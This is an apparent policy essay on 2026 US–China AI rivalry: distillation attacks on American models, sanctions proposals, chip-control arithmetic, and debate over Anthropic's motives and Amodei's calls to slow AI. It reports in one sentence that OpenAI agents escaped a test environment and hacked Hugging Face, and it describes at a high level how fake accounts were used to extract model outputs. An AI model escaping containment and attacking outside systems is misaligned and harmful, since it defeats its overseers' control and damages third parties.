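China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reported. TechRadar quoted an earlier denial by the Chinese embassy in Washington, which said Beijing takes intellectual property protection seriously. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations.

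The ministry's legal objection is stronger than its factual one. Anthropic asked Congress in May to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests existing law leaves some doubt.

### Sanctions, bills and companies' own defences

The White House set out its policy on 23 April in NSTM-4, a memorandum by Kratsios. He promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good practice with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties. Under a June memorandum, the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency were to work with companies to stop the theft or copying of their models, according to Government Executive (2026).

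The day before NSTM-4, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a tougher measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies behind distillation attacks and the networks that supply their fake accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers and update Congress every year for three years. Officials would vote on adding each company to the Entity List, and the president could also freeze its property.

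Just Security argues that this discretion gives the president leverage, since a threat works only if the government can withhold the punishment when the other side cooperates. The same discretion also lets the president do nothing. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the administration considered listing DeepSeek over alleged military ties but held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting with Xi Jinping. Bessent's sanctions threat in July had led to no Entity List designations by mid-October, and Zhou found no comprehensive new federal policy on distillation. The bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still awaited a final vote on 5 December.

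Severe sanctions would also partly recreate the ban on use that Amodei opposes. If the government blocked all dealings with Moonshot, American cloud companies could no longer pay it for a licence to host K3. Companies with products built on its models would face uncertainty too. Amodei wanted policies that deter distillation, but he did not say which penalties he would accept if they also restricted use of the models.

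The companies' own defences seem to have had more effect so far. In October, Anthropic reported early results showing that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data and 10 to 100 times less of its models' reasoning. Some honest developers had to change their software, and the safeguards could block up to 0.1 percent of harmless requests.

A month later, Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most direct sign that blocking distillation slows a Chinese developer, but it comes from one source and concerns one model. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week.

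Zhipu's alleged switch from Fable to less protected models shows why one company's defences aren't enough. American developers would need to warn each other about fake accounts quickly, but they fear that sharing this information could breach competition law. Just Security urges the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say that narrow security cooperation is lawful, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. This would impose a much smaller burden than sanctions and would not affect anyone who uses Chinese models lawfully.

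### Where the law could draw a line

Distillation is so common that a law against the technique itself would also affect American companies, including some that train on Chinese models. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its model Inkling. That was lawful, but the terms of use for GPT and Claude forbid using their answers this way.

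In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objected to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it lumps ordinary training together with fraud and other abuse. This is a good objection to a broad law, but not to punishing a company that uses stolen payment cards.

Congress could instead make it illegal to train on a model's answers in breach of the model's terms of use. The companies that sell the leading models would then decide by contract which competitors may train on their models' answers, and the government would enforce their decisions. The law could apply to a startup that trained a small model on a few thousand answers as well as to Alibaba.

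Deception is a better test of what to penalize. Using false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen API keys is wrong whatever the data is for, as is secretly copying customers' conversations. Investigators can look for these acts without deciding how similar two models are. Congress could reserve the heaviest penalties for campaigns above a set size.

This line would still miss some copying. A company might buy conversations from a vendor that obtained them honestly, or distil an open-weight model whose maker had copied a closed one. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which makes it harder to tell where a student's abilities came from. If Moonshot did copy Claude, Thinking Machines may have lawfully acquired some of Claude's behaviour from Kimi.

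### Whether fewer chips would mean less distillation

Anthropic claims that chip controls also limit distillation. In February it wrote that extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips, and in May that Chinese developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the White House address the same link.

Collecting the answers takes very little compute, because the American company's chips produce them. Training on them is fairly cheap too. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 5,000 tokens, and the student used 50 billion parameters at a time. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

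6 × 50 billion × 755 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²³ operations

Under the November rule, a data centre can rent up to about 760 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips would finish one pass through the data in about nine days. That is about 159,000 chip-hours, or 6 percent of what DeepSeek reported for training V3.

So the controls can't do much to stop the copying itself. They can limit the size of the model a developer trains beforehand, and the experiments with small student models suggest that size matters. They can also limit further training afterwards, which uses more compute. Anthropic is right that fewer chips would make distilled models worse, but its statement about extraction is too strong.

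Tighter chip controls may also make distillation more attractive, because a developer short of chips is less able to find a method itself instead of copying the result. According to the Reuters review, Chinese efforts to use the output of American models were partly a response to the chip restrictions.

### What action on distillation adds to chip controls

Amodei's need for a second measure weakens the case for relying on chip controls to produce the longer lead that Anthropic wants, but not his claim that China can't overtake the United States without American chips.

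By the earlier estimates, ending smuggling and renting would add three or four months to the present lag of about three months. Ending distillation would add at most another five or six. Together they might produce a lag of 11 to 13 months, around the bottom of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24. Neither measure alone would be likely to bring the lag into that range, so Amodei has good reason to ask for both.

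The blog Interconnected argues that losing distillation would set Chinese companies back only temporarily. They could pay people to write and check training data, as American companies do, though hiring would do less to make up for a shortage of chips. Independent developers such as Moonshot would probably suffer most from losing distillation, since Alibaba and ByteDance have more money and data of their own.

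A crackdown on distilling closed American models also conflicts with another popular American policy. The House Homeland Security Committee wants American companies to offer better open-weight models as an alternative to Chinese ones. Chinese developers could download those models and distil them without fake accounts, and would have access to the teacher model's full output probabilities. The closer these open-weight models come to the frontier, the less the crackdown can achieve.

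## Commercial motives and cooperation with China

A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's revenue as well as the American lead in AI, and tighter chip controls might do the same. A company that runs Kimi K3 instead of Claude pays Anthropic nothing. Many critics therefore attacked Amodei's motives rather than his reasoning. Others thought his position was self-defeating because he wanted both to hold China back and to get its agreement on safety.

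### The charge of self-interest

In July David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, Axios reported. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that Sacks repeated in August his charge that Amodei's strategy was "regulatory capture", which means turning regulation to a company's own advantage. Sacks believed Anthropic was frightening the government into strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would shut out startups and open models. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

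The investor Gavin Baker went further on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei expects. The signatories of Nvidia's open letter had argued about competition in more general terms.

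Chinese commentators made similar accusations in September. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the state-run Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open models (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thought the motive was to raise Anthropic's market value. If the public comes to believe that AI will decide national security, Liu said, investors will treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" and pay more for it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

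Amodei had answered the July version of the charge in his post. He opposed a ban on use. He conceded that it "would protect US AI companies from competition", but wrote that this had never been his goal.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the accusation. A company that only wanted to get rid of cheap competitors would prefer a ban, because American customers would have to stop using K3 at once. Chip controls leave K3 in use and can only slow the development of its successors.

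But Anthropic gave up little by opposing a ban, because officials had already blocked several proposals and most of the industry was against the idea. Chip controls could also serve the same commercial interest as a ban, though more slowly. With fewer chips, Moonshot would release its next model later and have less capacity to serve paying customers in every country, not only in the United States. Over several years, that could be worth more to Anthropic than an American ban. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips, which should be cheaper and easier to get if Chinese companies can't bid for them.

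The timing of Amodei's argument counts in his favour. He had called for stronger chip controls some weeks before his essay of January 2025, when DeepSeek had only just come close to American models. Anthropic also gives up Chinese customers by not selling Claude in China. There was little sign in 2026 that open models were hurting the company. In May Anthropic wrote that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier ones. Kahn noted that a month after K3's launch, Bloomberg put Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May. Anthropic may still want to head off future competitors, but panic over K3 is an unlikely explanation for the argument.

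In August Amodei added on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. This answers Sacks on testing but not the charge about chips, since the chip controls make no exception for small Chinese developers, and Moonshot is much smaller than Anthropic.

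### Interests on the other side

Amodei's opponents have money at stake too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and it gains whenever another company buys hardware to run an open model. Microsoft and Amazon can rent out the servers that run open-weight models. Investors such as Baker back companies that may benefit from cheap AI.

Some companies have interests on both sides. Amazon signed the open letter, though State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's largest investor. OpenAI and Google also signed, even though they sell mostly closed models, as Anthropic does, so a company's business model is a poor guide to where it stood in this dispute.

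Amodei's motives don't determine whether he is right, since SMIC's factories will produce the same number of chips whoever profits from the shortage. Nor do Jensen Huang's motives determine whether he is right about selling to China, which would make Nvidia richer. People who distrust either man can still check his argument if it rests on public evidence.

Anthropic's commercial motives matter more when outsiders cannot check its claims, such as its figures on distillation. They also matter in assessing Amodei's forecasts of how soon AI will become decisive in war, which depend heavily on judgement, and in considering why a post barely mentioned the drawbacks of chip controls.

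Motive also bears on who should write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objected to letting the AI industry police itself. Anthropic's draft bill, which would let developers pay their own evaluators, shows why this worry is reasonable even about a sincere company.

### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

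Anthropic had itself been subject to an export control a few weeks before the July dispute. A Commerce Department order of 12 June led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, the government lifted the control on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June.

Some technologists blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the order. The Financial Times found that five in every 1,000 words in the company's and Amodei's statements, articles and social media posts from 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ars Technica carried the analysis on 22 June 2026 in *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*. The Decoder also wrote that Amodei's warnings about his own models had helped prompt the order, but that he was at least consistent.

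The count shows that Anthropic mentioned danger about eight times as often as OpenAI, but it doesn't show why the government acted. A sentence opposing restrictions would presumably raise the total as much as one asking for them. The models themselves also gave officials reason to worry. The warnings plausibly made an order more likely, but it is hard to say by how much.

Liu expected talk of national security to raise Anthropic's value. In June the government did treat Anthropic's models as a matter of national security, and the company lost the use of its two best products for weeks. If Anthropic's warnings contributed to this, they hurt the company commercially. That is only modest evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, because it may not have foreseen the outcome.

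The June order determined who could use a finished service, whereas chip controls limit what a rival can build and may take a year or more to have an effect. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and customers in allied countries, took effect almost immediately, and was just as easy to reverse. It did nothing to stop Chinese companies from training their own models, apart from cutting off two models they could have distilled. In that respect it was more like a ban on using Chinese models than the chip controls Amodei supports.

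The order may also have helped Chinese developers. Kahn wrote that potential customers, especially in Europe, learned from it not to rely on American frontier models for anything essential. More American companies also began talking about open models, the most capable of which were Chinese. The British government started to assess the harm that losing access to American models would do, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarised in August. Chip controls give foreign customers less reason to switch, because Claude remains available to them.

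### Slowing China down while asking for its help

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He wrote that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that this could make AI advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside every frontier company, and companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

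Amodei would slow American companies only as far as their lead over CCP-linked projects allows. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes his warning that if they slow more than that, those projects "will pull ahead". Amodei therefore repeated his requests on chips, smuggling, remote access and distillation. Global Times quotes his claim that these measures, if carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

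This gave the chip controls a new purpose in September. As well as preventing Chinese military superiority, which had been the aim in July, they were now supposed to give American companies time to work on safety. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By the earlier estimates, ending smuggling, renting and distillation might stretch the American lead from three months to about a year, the lower end of his range.

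American companies would also use up the lead by slowing down. If they fell back by 12 months, China would be level with them, and Amodei's plan would leave no lead to negotiate from.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, rather than a year or two. Lifland thinks this probably requires an agreement with China. The United States would first pause its own AI research to show Beijing that it was serious, then negotiate, and try to slow China down only if the talks failed.

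#### Chinese reactions

Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told Global Times that Amodei's argument was contradictory. Xiang said Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly sought to widen the American lead.

The Chinese government's position was less clear. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". But the ministry had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay came out, in a statement about the distillation accusations. In that statement, carried in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United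 States suppressed Chinese AI companies, and said China was willing to hold the AI dialogue the two presidents had agreed on.

Some Chinese researchers reacted more angrily. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026), who found the comparison abhorrent, reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the post. Zhang also describes explaining Amodei's views to a Chinese acquaintance in the AI field, who could hardly believe that Amodei supported export controls simply because he believed in democracy. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for commercial motives behind such statements, so the charge of self-interest makes it harder to persuade people in China to accept Amodei's offer of cooperation.

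The language Anthropic's CEO uses about China probably doesn't help cooperation. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser wrote that China was unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". The letter cited a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against a common threat. But the study concerned public opinion, and governments often negotiate with countries they denounce.

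#### Testing and slowing down are different requests

The charge of contradiction fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. His hopes for safety testing rested on China's interest in preventing biological attacks, which China can have whether it is three months or two years behind. Testing whether models help with bioweapons doesn't require China to accept a weaker position. Shultz reported that in a CBS interview after the September essay, Amodei again named a treaty on AI and biological weapons as the kind of agreement that might be possible.

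Xiang has a point about an agreement to slow down, which would require much more of China. If both countries slowed by the same amount, China would give up its chance of catching up just when, by Amodei's own account, AI matters most to the balance of power.

Testing has a downside for China too, since a developer whose model failed might have to keep the weights private, which would reduce the influence China gains from its open models. Sacks predicted that China would not accept the same constraints as the United States, while Kahn pointed out that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content. Labelling is a far smaller demand than blocking a release, so Kahn's example shows only that Beijing is willing to regulate AI for its own reasons.

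### Whether a lead helps in negotiations

Anthropic had answered the charge of contradiction in advance. It wrote in its May paper that the prospects for productive talks "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In the better of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, that advantage gives the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In February 2025, ChinaTalk's interviewer asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls despite the risks of a race. He replied that the two "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a race between equals.

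A large lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down, because China could not overtake it quickly. It is less obvious why a large lead would make China want a deal. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, responding to Amodei's January 2025 essay, argued instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because cooperation can let both countries obtain the technology at around the same time and keep the existing balance of power.

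A lead could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought an American company was close to human-level AI. He writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. This danger grows with the lead, so it is a stronger objection to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants than to a shorter lead.

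The history of nuclear weapons gives Anthropic's claim little support. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But the restrictions that the United States and its allies had on exporting advanced technology to the Soviet bloc in 1972 did not prevent the agreement. However, nobody can count training runs as reliably as the two countries could count missile silos by satellite.

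Events in 2026 provided some evidence that the United States can deny China chips while cooperating with it modestly. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded, while most of the chip controls stayed in place. However, a hotline doesn't require either country to give anything up. IFP, the think tank whose compute estimates appear above, also recommends both preserving American leadership in AI and using the official dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them.

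#### Using the controls as a bargaining chip

In October, the scholars Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib tried to reconcile pressure with cooperation. They argued that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use "the threat of throttling" China's progress to obtain a deal that binds both sides. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) is subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing". On this view, the United States can offer to relax the controls, or refrain from tightening them, in return for an agreement.

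Amodei seems unwilling to make that offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he wanted the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the United States keeps the controls whatever China does, agreeing would not improve China's access to chips. China could still want an agreement because it fears an AI accident or a biological attack. That fear may be enough for it to accept shared safety tests, but probably not a slowdown.

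If the United States offered to relax its export controls in a deal with China, more H200 chips might not win many concessions, because Beijing spent most of 2026 limiting imports of the H200s that Washington was willing to license. China would probably value chipmaking equipment more, but it could use that equipment to make chips for years after a deal collapsed. If the deal supplied chips instead, the United States could at least stop new shipments as soon as China broke the agreement.
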